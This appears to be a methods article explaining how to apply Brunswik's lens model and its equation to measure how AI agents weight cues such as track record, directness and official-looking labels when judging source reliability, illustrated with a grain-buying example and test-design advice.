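# How Well AI Agents Weight Cues When Judging the Reliability of Sources and Collaborators

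## Reliability judgments and the cues behind them

An AI agent that gathers information for someone has to judge which sources are reliable, and it usually relies on outward signs because it cannot check the information itself. For example, an agent that buys wheat for a flour mill needs to know how many tonnes are in the silos of a distant port before it places today's order. A broker's newsletter gives 41,000 tonnes, a data feed from the company that operates the silos gives 48,000, and a statistics portal gives 56,000. The port authority won't publish a physical count for three weeks, so the agent has to judge the figures by what it can see of each source.

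| Source | Past record | Directness | Official-looking label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's newsletter | right on 45 of its last 50 figures | passes on other people's counts | no |
| Silo operator's feed | right on 35 of 50 | operator measures the silos itself | no |
| Statistics portal | right on 25 of 50 | passes on other people's counts | yes, a crest and the word "official" |

### Cues, criterion and judgment

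Psychologists who study human judgment divide this problem into a criterion, cues and a judgment. The *criterion* is the true quantity the agent is trying to judge, in this case how often a source's figures turn out to be right. A *cue* is an observable sign the agent uses to infer the criterion, such as the past record, the directness of the evidence or the label. The *judgment* is what the agent concludes, for instance a rating of each source from 0 to 100. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues explain in *Brunswik’s Lens Model* that a judge has direct access only to the cues, which are typically fallible.

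A source's past record is only a sample of its performance, though it is close enough to the criterion that the two are easily confused. A source that is right 80% of the time in the long run will still, by luck, get 45 or more out of 50 about one time in twenty. A record can also become outdated. If the silo operator replaced a faulty gauge last month, the record of 35 out of 50 describes the old gauge.

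*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) defines the first two cues in a way that experimenters can use with language models. Past record is how often a source's earlier reports matched later trusted verification. Directness distinguishes an original observer from a relay, which transmits a record faithfully and adds no observation of its own. The newsletter and the portal are both relays by this definition. If they had printed the same figure, the agent would still have to ask whether both had copied it from the same clerk, because the two reports would then count as only one.

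*Cue validity* is the strength of the relation between a cue and the criterion in a given environment. Three sources are far too few to measure it. An investigator would need to collect, say, two hundred grain sources, note which of them carry an official-looking label and how often each was right, and compute the correlation between the two, a number from −1 to 1 that is zero where there is no linear relation. The result depends on the environment as well as the cue. A state crest may be an excellent sign of reliability where the law restricts its use and the office behind it sends out its own inspectors, but it may be almost useless on the open web, where anyone can copy it. The psychologist Egon Brunswik called this quantity "ecological validity", but "cue validity" is clearer because Brunswik's term has since acquired a second meaning. According to the abstract of *Ecological Validity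 and “Ecological Validity”*, Martin Orne adapted the term to refer to whether experimental findings generalize outside the laboratory.

*Cue utilization*, the corresponding measure for the agent, is the strength of the relation between a cue and the agent's judgments across the same cases. Investigators calculate it from the agent's ratings rather than its explanations, because a model may correctly identify the source with the better record when asked and still give that record no weight when choosing. If the label correlates 0.05 with being right and 0.60 with the agent's ratings across the two hundred grain sources, it influences the agent far more than it should. *Achievement*, the overall result, is the correlation between the agent's judgments and the criterion.

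One complication is that cues tend to occur together. If real statistics offices mostly collect their own data, an agent that looks only at labels will benefit from directness without considering it. It may judge reliability quite well, but its accuracy will fall in a market where official labels are uninformative.

### What a reliability judgment does not settle

*Reliance* means acting on another party's output, and it depends on the stakes and the alternatives as well as on how reliable the agent judges that party to be. Zhang and colleagues take this distinction between judging and relying from research on how people use advice, where evaluating an adviser and deciding how much to rely on the advice are separate steps. Suppose the newsletter is right nine times in ten, and the mill could hire an inspector for 2,000 euros who would settle the question today. If a wrong figure would cost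 the mill 5,000 euros, relying on the newsletter carries an expected loss of 500 euros, which is less than the inspector's fee, so the agent should not hire the inspector. If a wrong figure would cost 100,000 euros, the expected loss is 10,000 euros and the agent should send the inspector. The agent's rating of the newsletter is the same in both cases. An agent can judge reliability correctly and still fail at *calibrated reliance*, which means relying, checking or declining as the evidence and the costs warrant.

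Judging a source is also different from judging a single claim. The newsletter has been wrong five times in fifty, and today's figure may be wrong too. The agent may also know things about the claim independently of its source. If the silos hold at most 52,000 tonnes, the portal's figure of 56,000 is false, however good the portal's record is. The quality of the evidence matters too. Zhang and colleagues vary it by leaving out part of the identifier that links a log entry or photograph to the right object, while keeping the reported value legible. In the silo example, this would be a clear gauge reading with half the silo number cut off. NATO intelligence analysts record the two judgments separately, rating the source with a letter from A to F and the item with a number from 1 to 6.

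Scoring a single answer cannot show whether a model gave a source too much weight. In one multiple-choice case from *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly under a neutral prompt. It kept its answer when the prompt attributed a wrong option to a source with 20% reliability, but switched to the wrong option when the source had 90% reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* acknowledges that the 90% source deserves more weight than the 20% one. Determining whether the model gave it too much requires many cases in which sources of known reliability are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

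### Where agents face such choices

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. An agent is a language model that has a goal and can act through tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users often state the goal in ordinary language, and the tools include memory, a computer interface and a web browser. The agent plans a step, uses a tool, reads the result and plans again. A database result, a stranger's blog post and a message from another agent all reach it in much the same form, mostly as text, so it has to judge how reliable each one is from whatever cues it carries.

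Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists most of the situations in which an agent has to judge reliability. Claude may deal with people other than those it works for and with other AI agents, for example when it negotiates against one. It receives tool results, documents and search results. It may also direct copies of itself as subagents, and it should treat what they send back as information to weigh, not as instructions. Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgment with all of these and gives two easy cases: the output of a well-established programming tool deserves trust unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and content from low-quality websites deserves skepticism. The wheat sources lie in between. When a broker has an excellent record but has never visited a silo, the agent has to weigh the record against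 the lack of firsthand knowledge.

### From Heider's lens to Hammond's clinicians

The framework for studying such trade-offs is the lens model, which began as an account of vision. The Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider introduced the lens analogy in his 1926 essay *Ding und Medium* ("Thing and Medium"). In passages translated by Wolf (2003) in *Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik*, Heider observes that a lens filters out unwanted light and also reunites the varied rays that come from one point. It can do this because the rays in some sense "mean" the points they started from. Egon Brunswik, who was in regular contact with Heider, published a provisional lens model in 1934 and the full version in 1952, with a note crediting Heider's papers with the groundwork. Wolf considers Heider the true originator of the analogy.

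Brunswik added the idea that cues are only probabilistically related to objects. A perceiver cannot directly access an object's size or distance and has to infer them from cues such as the retinal image, color and clarity, which also vary for reasons unrelated to the object. No cue is dependable, so the perceiver learns to use several and to substitute one for another when it is missing, which Brunswik called vicarious functioning. An agent judging a new source with no track record has to do the same and rely on directness instead. Brunswik attributed some errors to the perceiver's imperfections, but he thought the more essential cause was the loose connection between objects and their cues in the environment. His model is therefore symmetrical, with the environment on one side of the cues and the judge on the other, and a study that measures only the judge leaves out how the cues relate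 to the environment.

In notebooks excerpted by Wolf, Heider complains that his lens had become a simplistic statistical model that merely adds up separate signals, whereas he expected the signals to combine systematically, more like a grammar. His complaint partly applies to the wheat agent. If the broker is a relay, its record of 45 out of 50 reflects the accuracy of whoever it was copying from, and loses much of its meaning if the broker changes informants. An original observer's record doesn't have this problem because it reflects the observer's own accuracy. How much the record should count therefore depends on directness, which a plain sum of the two cues doesn't capture.

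Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, took the model out of perception research. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) recounts that his 1955 paper drew on data from his own student Todd. Ten clinical psychologists judged the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond correlated each clinician's judgments with the criterion, the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation, or achievement, was 0.47.

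Much of the clinicians' inaccuracy came from the limited information they had. To examine the other side of the lens, Hammond used multiple regression to find the weighted sum of the four most valid Rorschach cues that best predicted the IQ scores. That sum correlated 0.479 with the scores, barely more than the median clinician's judgments did. When the clinicians also had the record of what the patients had said during the test, their median rose to 0.64. But not every clinician weighted the cues well. Hammond found that some used invalid cues and others neglected valid ones, and Todd found that clinicians could not accurately state the weights they were using.

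Hammond then applied regression to the clinicians' own judgments. For each clinician, he computed the weighted sum of cues that best reproduced the clinician's judgments of 39 patients, then used it to predict the same clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between prediction and judgment was 0.85. People who could not describe their own weights still judged much as if they had them, and an outsider could estimate those weights from their judgments. Hammond later conceded that he had overemphasized multiple regression and that the lens model does not require it.

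In a companion study by another student, Herring, clinicians used psychological tests to predict how patients would respond to surgical anesthesia. The study had no objective outcome to serve as a criterion for the predictions, so Hammond could compare two judges' weights but could not say which judge was right.

### Three ways to fail

Dhami and Mumpower quote a summary by the psychologist Ray Cooksey, who says that correct judgment depends on how predictable the world is, how well the judge knows it, and how consistently the judge applies that knowledge. A reliability judgment can fail because of any of the three, and the lens model equation has a separate term for each. Suppose a wheat agent rates a source by taking its past record in percent and adding 5 points if the source does its own measuring. It gives the newsletter 90, the silo operator 75 and the portal 50. Assume that these weights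 have suited the grain market so far.

The cues may be uninformative. Suppose the port's new owner seals the silos and removes the gauges, so all three sources start guessing. The agent's ratings are as sensible and steady as before, but they no longer predict which source will be right. Changing the weights won't help. The agent needs a new cue or a way to check the sources' claims, and without either it should trust every source less.

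An agent's weights may be wrong. A different agent starts every source at 40 points, adds a fifth of its record in percent, and adds 35 more for an official-looking label. The newsletter now gets 58, the operator 54 and the portal 85. This agent is consistent, but it will pick the worst of the three every time because it misweights the information it has. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies the lens model to language models as judges and reports an extreme case. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Simple word statistics separated the two kinds of text well, so valid cues were available, but the models' answers did not separate them and often ranked the texts in reverse order.

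The agent may instead apply good weights inconsistently. It uses the first rule on average, but its ratings vary by twenty points from one run to the next, perhaps because the sources came in a different order or because the model's output is partly random. The newsletter gets 90 in the morning but 70 in the afternoon, which puts it below the silo operator's 75. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people, too, often make different judgments from identical cues. Teaching this agent that records matter more than crests would be useless, since its weights already reflect that. Averaging its ratings over several runs would help it a good deal, but would not help the agent that relies on crests.

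## The lens model equation step by step

The lens model equation splits an agent's achievement into parts that reflect how informative the cues are, how well the agent weights them and how consistently it uses them. To use the equation, an investigator needs a table with one row per source and columns for the cues, the agent's rating and how often the source was right.

### Two regressions on the same cues

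Linear regression takes several columns of such a table and finds the weighted sum of them that comes closest to another column, meaning the one with the smallest total of squared errors. The lens model applies it twice to the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write one equation for the environment and one for the judge. With three cues, they are:

criterion = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + U_e

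judgment = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + U_s

For the grain sources, x₁ is the past record, x₂ is directness and x₃ is the official-looking label. The first regression finds the weights b that best predict how often a source is right, and the second finds the weights w that best reproduce the agent's ratings. The residuals U_e and U_s are the parts of the criterion and the judgment, respectively, that the weighted sums do not explain. The subscript e stands for the environment and s for the subject, psychologists' term for the person or agent being studied.

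The arithmetic is simplest when every column is standardized, that is, measured in standard deviations from its own average. A source with x₁ = 1 then has a record one standard deviation better than the average source's. Standardizing is optional because it leaves every correlation unchanged. *Comments on the “Lens Model” Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks* (Castellan, 1973) formulates the model in matrix notation without standardizing.

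The weights w in the second regression summarize how the agent's ratings vary with the cues across a set of sources. They don't show how the language model arrived at any one rating, and even a good fit doesn't mean that the agent adds up weighted cues. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, say only that a judge can be modeled "as if" using a linear formula, because many different processes produce judgments that a weighted sum reproduces well.

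### Why the cross terms vanish

Call the two weighted sums P_e and P_s, with P for "predicted". The criterion is then P_e + U_e and the judgment is P_s + U_s. The correlation between two standardized columns is the average of their products, row by row, so multiplying out the two sums gives four averages:

r_a = avg(P_e × P_s) + avg(P_e × U_s) + avg(U_e × P_s) + avg(U_e × U_s)

The two in the middle, which pair a prediction with a residual, are both zero. In P_e × U_s, the residual U_s is what remains of the agent's ratings after the regression removes everything a weighted sum of the cues can reproduce. If U_s still tended to rise with the past record, a slightly larger weight on the record would have reduced the squared errors, and the regression would have produced that weight instead. U_s must therefore be uncorrelated with each of the three cues. Lancaster University's *Residuals vs.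 Explanatory variables* gives the proof in a few lines of matrix algebra. Since P_e is a weighted sum of the same three cues, U_s is uncorrelated with P_e as well. The same reasoning with the roles exchanged shows that U_e × P_s is zero.

The proof requires both regressions to use the same cues and sources and to minimize squared errors. If an investigator estimates the environment's weights from two hundred sources and the agent's from fifty others, or uses a method that shrinks the weights, the cross terms may not be zero. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds even if the true relations aren't linear, the residuals aren't normally distributed, or the linear models fit badly.

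What remains is to turn the first and last averages into correlations. R_e is the correlation between the criterion and P_e, and its square is the share of the criterion's variance that the cues account for. P_e therefore has a standard deviation of R_e, and U_e has one of √(1 − R_e²). The agent's side works the same way with R_s. If G is the correlation between P_e and P_s, and C is the correlation between U_e and U_s, then:

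r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Carolyn Hursch, Kenneth Hammond and Jack Hursch introduced the first lens model equation in 1964, but this form comes from Ledyard Tucker, a specialist in the statistics of psychological measurement who refereed their manuscript for *Psychological Review*. Hammond recalls in the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2004* (2004) that Tucker worked out a simpler and more coherent version "merely to help us along". Hammond was so impressed that he urged the editor to publish the review. Tucker was astonished, since he had found nothing wrong with the manuscript, but he rewrote his review around the new term G. It appeared as a three-page article, *A suggested alternative formulation in the developments by Hursch, Hammond, and Hursch* (1964).

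### What the terms measure

*Predictability* (R_e) is the highest achievement that any weighted sum of the cues can reach. It depends on both the environment and the list of cues. Adding a valid cue to the list raises R_e even if the grain market stays the same. If every source starts guessing, R_e falls to about zero, even though the agent has not changed.

*Consistency* (R_s) is the correlation between the agent's ratings and the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces them. The name can be misleading, because an agent that follows a rule perfectly may still have a low R_s if the rule isn't a weighted sum of the listed cues. Dhami and Mumpower note that Hammond and his colleagues came to call R_s "cognitive control" and kept "consistency" for agreement between repeated judgments of identical cases. Testing whether an agent is erratic therefore also requires running it more than once on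 the same sources.

*Matching* (G) is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It depends on the proportions among the agent's weights, not their size, so an agent whose weights are all half the environment's still has a G of 1. With uncorrelated cues, G reaches 1 only if the proportions are right, but correlated cues can produce a high G even when the agent relies on the wrong one. For example, if only the past record predicts which sources are right, the agent looks only at labels, and records and labels correlate 0.9, then G is 0.9.

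The product G × R_s measures the agent's skill apart from the environment. When C is zero, it equals achievement divided by R_e. Hogarth and Karelaia call it "linear cognitive ability", and they credit Lindell with an earlier name, "performance". Investigators can use it to compare agents tested in different markets. For example, an agent with an r_a of 0.40 where R_e is 0.50 has a G × R_s of 0.80. An agent with an r_a of 0.50 where R_e is 0.90 has higher achievement because its task was easier, but its G × R_s is only 0.56.

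The first application of the equation showed why the separate terms are useful. Grebstein had asked clinicians with three levels of training to predict the IQ scores of 30 patients from ten Rorschach cues, and he concluded that performance did not increase with experience. Hammond, Hursch and Todd reanalyzed his data in 1964, as Dhami and Mumpower recount. R_e was 0.79, though fitting ten weights to 30 patients will overstate it. The three groups were about equal in R_s and C, but the better-trained clinicians had a higher G. They had learned something about which cues to use, which Grebstein had missed.

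### Two agents with the same achievement

Suppose the three cues are uncorrelated across a large set of grain sources, and the environment's weights are 0.6 for the past record, 0.5 for directness and 0 for the label. When standardized cues are uncorrelated, the squared weights sum to the squared multiple correlation. R_e² is therefore 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, so R_e is 0.78. Suppose also that C is zero.

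Agent A has weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. Its R_s² is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.94, so R_s is 0.97 and the cues determine its ratings almost completely. Multiplying the agent's weights by the environment's, cue by cue, and adding the results gives the average of P_e × P_s, which is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.28. Dividing this by R_e × R_s gives a G of 0.37. The agent's main error is giving labels a weight of 0.9 when their weight in the environment is 0. For example, a source might have average directness, a record two standard deviations below average and a label that looks one standard deviation more official than average. The agent's weights put this source 0.3 above average, while the environment's put it 1.2 below.

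Agent B has weights of 0.275, 0.230 and 0. They are less than half the size of the environment's weights but in almost exactly the same proportion, so G is 1. But R_s² is only 0.13, which makes R_s 0.36. When a source is one standard deviation above average in both record and directness, agent B's ratings of it have a mean about 0.5 standard deviations above average. The part of its ratings unrelated to the cues has a standard deviation of 0.93, so the source still often gets a below-average rating.

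| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on record, directness, label | 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.275, 0.230, 0 |
| Matching, G | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Consistency, R_s | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Skill apart from the environment, G × R_s | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Predictability, R_e | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Achievement, r_a | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The two agents reach the same achievement for opposite reasons, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. Comparing their weights directly would not be enough either. Agent B's weights are small only because so much of its rating is unrelated to the cues. Its weight of 0.275 on the past record, slightly below agent A's 0.3, therefore does not mean that B undervalues records more than A does. Averaging repeated ratings would reduce the unrelated variation in B's ratings, but it would not help A.

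That last point assumes that agent B is erratic, which the investigator can check by running it twice on the same sources. If the variation that the cues don't explain is random from run to run, the two sets of ratings should correlate at about R_s², or 0.13. If they correlate at 0.90, the agent is following a consistent rule that the three cues don't capture, and averaging its ratings would only reproduce that rule more exactly.

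An achievement of 0.28 is low in practical terms. Hogarth and Karelaia show how to convert a correlation into the chance of picking the better of two options, assuming that the criterion and the judgments are normally distributed. By their method, an agent with an r_a of 0.28 picks the more reliable of two randomly chosen sources about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The best weighted sum of the cues would be right 79% of the time. An agent that used only the past record would have an r_a of 0.6 and would be right about 70% of the time. Hogarth and Karelaia use the single best cue as a benchmark. To beat it, an agent needs a G × R_s above that cue's validity divided by R_e. Here the threshold is 0.6 / 0.78 = 0.77, more than twice the value for either agent, so both would judge reliability better if they used only the past record.

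### What a nonzero C can mean

The examples so far have set C to zero, which means that the variation in the criterion that the cues don't explain is uncorrelated with the variation in the agent's ratings that they don't explain. Karelaia and Hogarth write that these residuals may be correlated because the investigator may have omitted a cue or the judge may be using the cues nonlinearly.

Suppose the table leaves out whether a source publishes its counting method, and that this cue is uncorrelated with the other three. Suppose both the criterion and agent B's ratings depend on it with a weight of 0.4. Its influence is then in both residuals. It adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to achievement, raising agent B's r_a from 0.28 to 0.44, and C becomes 0.16 / (√0.39 × √0.87), or about 0.27. The agent is using information about sources that G and R_s don't capture. Adding the missing column to the table returns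 C to zero and raises R_e and R_s.

A nonlinear rule has the same effect if the agent and the environment share it. For example, how much a good record should count depends on directness. If both cues are symmetrically distributed and independent, their product is uncorrelated with either one, and no weighted sum of the cues can reproduce it. An agent that accounts for this interaction will have a positive C. Dhami and Mumpower therefore treat C as a second measure of knowledge alongside G, though they cite Stewart's view that the nonlinear part is negligible in most judgment tasks.

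Human studies suggest that lens models may omit cues people use. Across 259 task environments, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.03 where the experimenter gave people the cue values, but 0.13 where people had to work out the cues for themselves. They infer that people who worked out their own cues were relying on information the investigators had left out of their models. Some of the difference may be artificial, because many experimental papers didn't report C and Karelaia and Hogarth then assumed it was zero. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it is relevant to agents. An agent that reads whole web pages, rather than a table of three cues, can pick up on wording, layout or dates that the investigators didn't record.

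A positive C also means that achievement can exceed R_e. R_e and R_s are upper limits on achievement, as Dhami and Mumpower call them, only when the C term adds nothing. Suppose an agent has obtained the answer key, so that its ratings equal the criterion exactly. G and C are then both 1 and R_s equals R_e, so the equation gives r_a = 0.61 + 0.39 = 1, well above the R_e of 0.78. In a less extreme case, Hammond's clinicians could draw on the patients' spoken responses, and the median clinician did better than the best weighted sum of the four Rorschach cues. When an agent's achievement is higher than R_e, the investigator should look for a missing cue or a leaked answer.

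A C of zero is weaker evidence. If the agent favors sources with short names, and name length is unrelated to reliability, the preference lowers R_s but doesn't affect C. The investigator might attribute the low R_s to random variation, and would need repeated runs to discover that a steady preference caused it. C may also be negative, which means that the agent's unlisted information or nonlinear rule is making its judgments less accurate.

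### Level and spread

All the terms in the equation are correlations, so they don't depend on the level or spread of the ratings. An agent could add ten points to every rating, or compress them into the range from 80 to 90 while keeping their relative spacing, and r_a would stay the same. EUMeTrain's training page *Correlation coefficient* warns meteorologists that linear bias in their forecasts doesn't affect the correlation either.

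This does no harm if the agent only has to choose the best of several sources, because only the order of the ratings matters. It can do harm when the agent must decide whether to rely on a source at all. Suppose a wrong figure would cost the flour mill 10,000 euros and an inspector costs 2,000. The agent should rely on a source only if it is right more than 80% of the time. If the agent overestimates every source by six points, it will rate a source that is right 76% of the time at 82 and skip the inspection. It expects to lose 1,800 euros, but the true expected loss is 2,400, more than the inspector's fee.

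To take level and spread into account, the investigator can use a skill score, which compares the agent's squared errors with those of a very simple alternative, always answering the average. The score is 1 for perfect judgments, 0 for judgments no better than the constant answer and negative for worse ones. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way of breaking it down in 1988, and climpred, a software package for checking climate predictions, includes his version. If r is the correlation between judgments and criterion, s stands for a standard deviation and m for a mean, then:

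skill = r² − (r − s_judgment / s_criterion)² − ((m_judgment − m_criterion) / s_criterion)²

The formula comes from expanding the mean squared error, which is (m_judgment − m_criterion)² + s_judgment² + s_criterion² − 2 × r × s_judgment × s_criterion. Always answering the average would give a mean squared error of s_criterion². Dividing the agent's error by this baseline, subtracting the result from 1 and rearranging gives the three terms. The first is the skill the agent would have if its ratings had the right level and spread. The second is the *conditional bias*, a penalty for ratings that are too spread out or too bunched together. The third is the *unconditional bias*, a penalty for ratings that are too high or too low on average.

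Suppose grain sources are right 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points. An agent's ratings correlate 0.59 with the truth and have the same standard deviation, but their average is 76, half a standard deviation too high. The skill score is 0.35 − 0.17 − 0.25, or about −0.07. An agent that rated every source 70 without looking at any of them would have smaller squared errors. The first agent's ratings still contain a good deal of information, though, and subtracting six points from each one raises the score to 0.18.

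The remaining penalty arises because the ratings vary too much for an agent of this accuracy. The conditional bias disappears only when the standard deviation of the ratings, divided by that of the truth, equals r, so an agent with an r of 0.59 should spread its ratings only 59% as widely as the truth. After subtracting six points, the investigator can multiply each rating's distance from 70 by 0.59. An original rating of 94 then becomes about 81, and the skill score rises to 0.35, the highest that a correlation of 0.59 allows. Neither adjustment changes the order of the sources. An investigator can apply the correction only after collecting enough outcomes to know the averages, the spreads and the correlation.

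Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill*, combined Murphy's score with the lens model. In the simplest case, where C is zero, r² in the first term becomes (G × R_e × R_s)² and the two biases are unchanged. Stewart and Lusk also split R_e and R_s into two parts each, giving seven components with G and the two biases. For the environment, they separate how predictable the criterion is from how faithfully the information system conveys the relevant facts. For the judge, they separate reliability in acquiring information from reliability in processing it. These distinctions suit an agent that works through tools. A search tool may return last year's record for the broker, or the agent may misread 45 out of 50 as 15 out of 50. The agent may also read the record correctly but give different ratings on different runs. Each of these faults lowers achievement,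 but only the last concerns how the agent turns the cues into a rating.

If agents A and B spread their ratings as widely as the true values, both do worse by this measure than if they answered the average every time. With an r of 0.28 and no error in the average, their skill score is 0.08 − 0.52, or −0.44. If they spread their ratings 28% as widely, the score rises to 0.08, barely better than answering the average.

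The score divides errors by the spread of the criterion, so comparing scores across different sets of sources requires care. Overestimating every source by six points lowers an agent's score by 0.25 in a market where reliability has a standard deviation of 12 points, but by 4 in a market where the standard deviation is 3. Reporting the correlation and the two biases alongside the total makes such differences visible. A forecast verification standard published by the Met Office similarly calls for separate information on the correlation, variance and bias terms.

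## How to design the test and estimate an agent's weights

A lens model test of an AI agent has six steps. The investigator chooses the judgment to test and a criterion that someone can check, lists the cues, samples the cases, collects repeated judgments, fits one regression to the criterion and another to the agent's judgments, and splits achievement into the terms of the lens model equation. The last two steps take only a few lines of code, but the earlier ones need more care because mistakes there can make a sound agent look erratic or hide an agent's bias.

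### The judgment, the criterion and the cues

The judgment and the criterion must concern the same quantity. For the grain sources, the investigator might ask the agent what percentage of a source's figures over the next six months will fall within 2% of the port's physical count. The criterion is then the percentage that did. If the investigator asks only how trustworthy the source is, the agent may reasonably give credit for things the criterion leaves out, such as a habit of publishing corrections, and the investigator will score this as a mistake.

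Reliability can be defined by the size of a source's errors instead of by its number of hits. A broker whose figures are always 3% too high never meets the 2% rule, but those figures may be more useful to the flour mill than figures from a source that is exact on most days and far off on the rest. Jon Bogard told a meeting of the Brunswik Society (2025) that people in 15 studies tended to rate forecasters by whether they named the right winner, although the size of a forecaster's errors is the better sign of skill. An investigator who shares that intuition and defines reliability by hits may penalize an agent for considering error size.

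The past record and the criterion must come from different periods, or the cue and the criterion will be the same measure. The criterion is also only a sample of each source's accuracy. Suppose the sources' long-run accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the investigator checks 50 later figures per source, chance adds variation of about 6 points, and even an agent that knew every source's long-run accuracy would reach an r_a of only 0.89. With ten figures per source, chance adds 14 points and the maximum falls to 0.65.

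The list of cues should cover what the agent can see, including cues the investigator considers worthless. If official-looking labels aren't on the list, an agent that follows them will merely seem inconsistent. The investigator should also record the cue values before looking at the agent's ratings, since it is easy to go back and find a cue that explains a puzzling rating.

The agent should not already know the answers to the test cases. *Exemplar-based judgment or direct recall* describes a similar problem in research on people. When participants recall the exact value of a case they studied earlier, they give that value regardless of the cues, which distorts the parameters of a model that assumes they worked out the answer from the cues. A language model may have read about a well-known source's errors during training. To reduce this risk, the investigator can use outcomes that became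 public after the language model's training data ends, or change the sources' names.

### Cases from the agent's world and cases made to order

In a *representative design*, which Brunswik argued for, the investigator draws the cases from the environment where the agent works, for example two hundred sources from its searches last year. The cues keep their natural correlations, and each source's history supplies a criterion, so the investigator can estimate every term in the equation, including G.

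In a *factorial design*, the investigator invents cases in which every level of one cue appears equally often with every level of the others. For example, combining five levels of past record with direct or relayed evidence and the presence or absence of a crest makes 20 sources. This design keeps the cues uncorrelated, and if the agent rates a source higher with a crest than without one when everything else is identical, the crest caused the difference.

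But an invented source has never been right or wrong about anything, so a purely factorial test has no criterion and therefore no achievement or R_e. It can show how much a crest changes the agent's rating, but not how much it should. Factorial cases also change how often each cue occurs, which can change the agent's standardized weight on a cue even when the agent treats that cue the same way. Suppose a crest always adds 10 points to the agent's rating. If half the sources have one, as in a factorial set, crests account for a standard deviation of 5 points in the ratings. If only one source in twenty has one, they account for 2.2 points.

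Artificial cases can also change how people judge. The newsletter of the Brunswik Society (2024) describes two experiments by Forsgren, Karreskog Rehbinder and Juslin on intransitive preferences, where someone prefers A to B and B to C but also C to A. A few participants had such preferences among monetary gambles, the usual laboratory material, but none had them in any of ten categories of everyday objects. In the same newsletter, Kopka and Feufel report comparing traditional written medical cases with cases based on real patients' descriptions. Laypeople decided to seek care in 85% of the traditional cases and 91% of the others.

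*The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* compared nurses' judgments of patients described on paper with their judgments of physically simulated patients. Consistency was about the same, but G was significantly lower for the simulated patients, meaning that the nurses' use of vital signs and symptoms corresponded less well to how those signs relate to the outcome. An agent may likewise have a higher G when it reads cues in a tidy three-column table than when it has to find the same cues on a cluttered web page.

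Kaufmann and colleagues observe that many studies cite Brunswik without using representative design. One reason is that such research is resource-intensive, as Kaufmann, Holleman and Dhami say in a discussion paper for the 2025 meeting. They suggest that generative AI could help to design the studies and analyze the data. When the judge is an AI agent, judgments take little effort to collect and experienced participants are easy to find, so most of the work is in checking what each source got right.

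The two designs measure different things, so a good test uses both. The investigator can estimate G and achievement from two hundred real sources, then take forty of them and change one cue at a time. Zhang and colleagues measure cue influence this way, holding the other relevant features fixed. The changes should be plausible. Swapping the track records of two similar brokers creates sources that could exist, but the agent may suspect a trick if a national statistics office is given a record of 10%.

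### Putting the cases to the agent

Each judgment should begin in a new conversation that contains no earlier cases, because those cases may affect the agent's answer. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs (2025)* fits several mathematical models to language models' estimates of a series of quantities. In one example, a Kalman filter best described GPT-5 Mini's answers, which means a formula that revises a running estimate after each new observation fit them better than the other models did. If an agent's rating of the fortieth source similarly depends on the previous thirty-nine, the regression will count that dependence as inconsistency.

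The order of the cues within each description should vary too, and so should the order of the sources when the agent compares them. *OSCAR (2026)* analyzes the error that arises when an analyst ranks candidates from AI judges' pairwise comparisons and ignores a position effect, such as a preference for whichever candidate comes first. If each pair appears equally often in both orders, a small position effect shifts the estimates only in proportion to its square, whereas with unbalanced orders the shift can be proportional to the effect itself. For closely matched sources shown in balanced order, ignoring a position effect of 0.4 in the log-odds would make a judge look about 4% less sensitive to the difference between them. Balancing the order therefore removes most of the error, and including position in the model removes the rest.

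Repeating the same prompt shows only the randomness in how the model generates its answer. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, recommends also varying the wording of the instruction, which shows how much the judgments depend on phrasing even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Three wordings, two orders and two runs of each combination give 12 judgments per source, or 2,400 for 200 sources.

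Agreement among repeated runs cannot replace a criterion. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications (2025)* tries to estimate a model's error rates from its repeated classifications alone. This generally works with five or more runs per case, but more similar runs provide less of the necessary information. With only four strongly correlated runs, the equations in one example had a second solution with error rates below the true ones, so an analyst could have overestimated the model's accuracy.

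### Ratings and choices

The investigator can ask the agent to rate each source or to choose between two. Ratings can go directly into the lens model equation, and they show whether the agent rates sources too high or spreads its ratings too widely. But if the agent gives 85 to nearly everything, there is little variation to analyze. Forced choices may then reveal preferences that the ratings hide, and they resemble an agent's task of picking one source from a page of search results. But each choice yields less information than a good rating and cannot show whether the agent would consider either source reliable enough to use.

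For choices, the usual tool is logistic regression. If p is the probability that the agent picks source A over source B, and each d is A's value on a cue minus B's, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + v₃d₃

The constant a measures any preference for the source in A's position. When A's record is one standard deviation better than B's and everything else is equal, the agent picks A 77% of the time if v₁ is 1.2 and 92% of the time if v₁ is 2.4.

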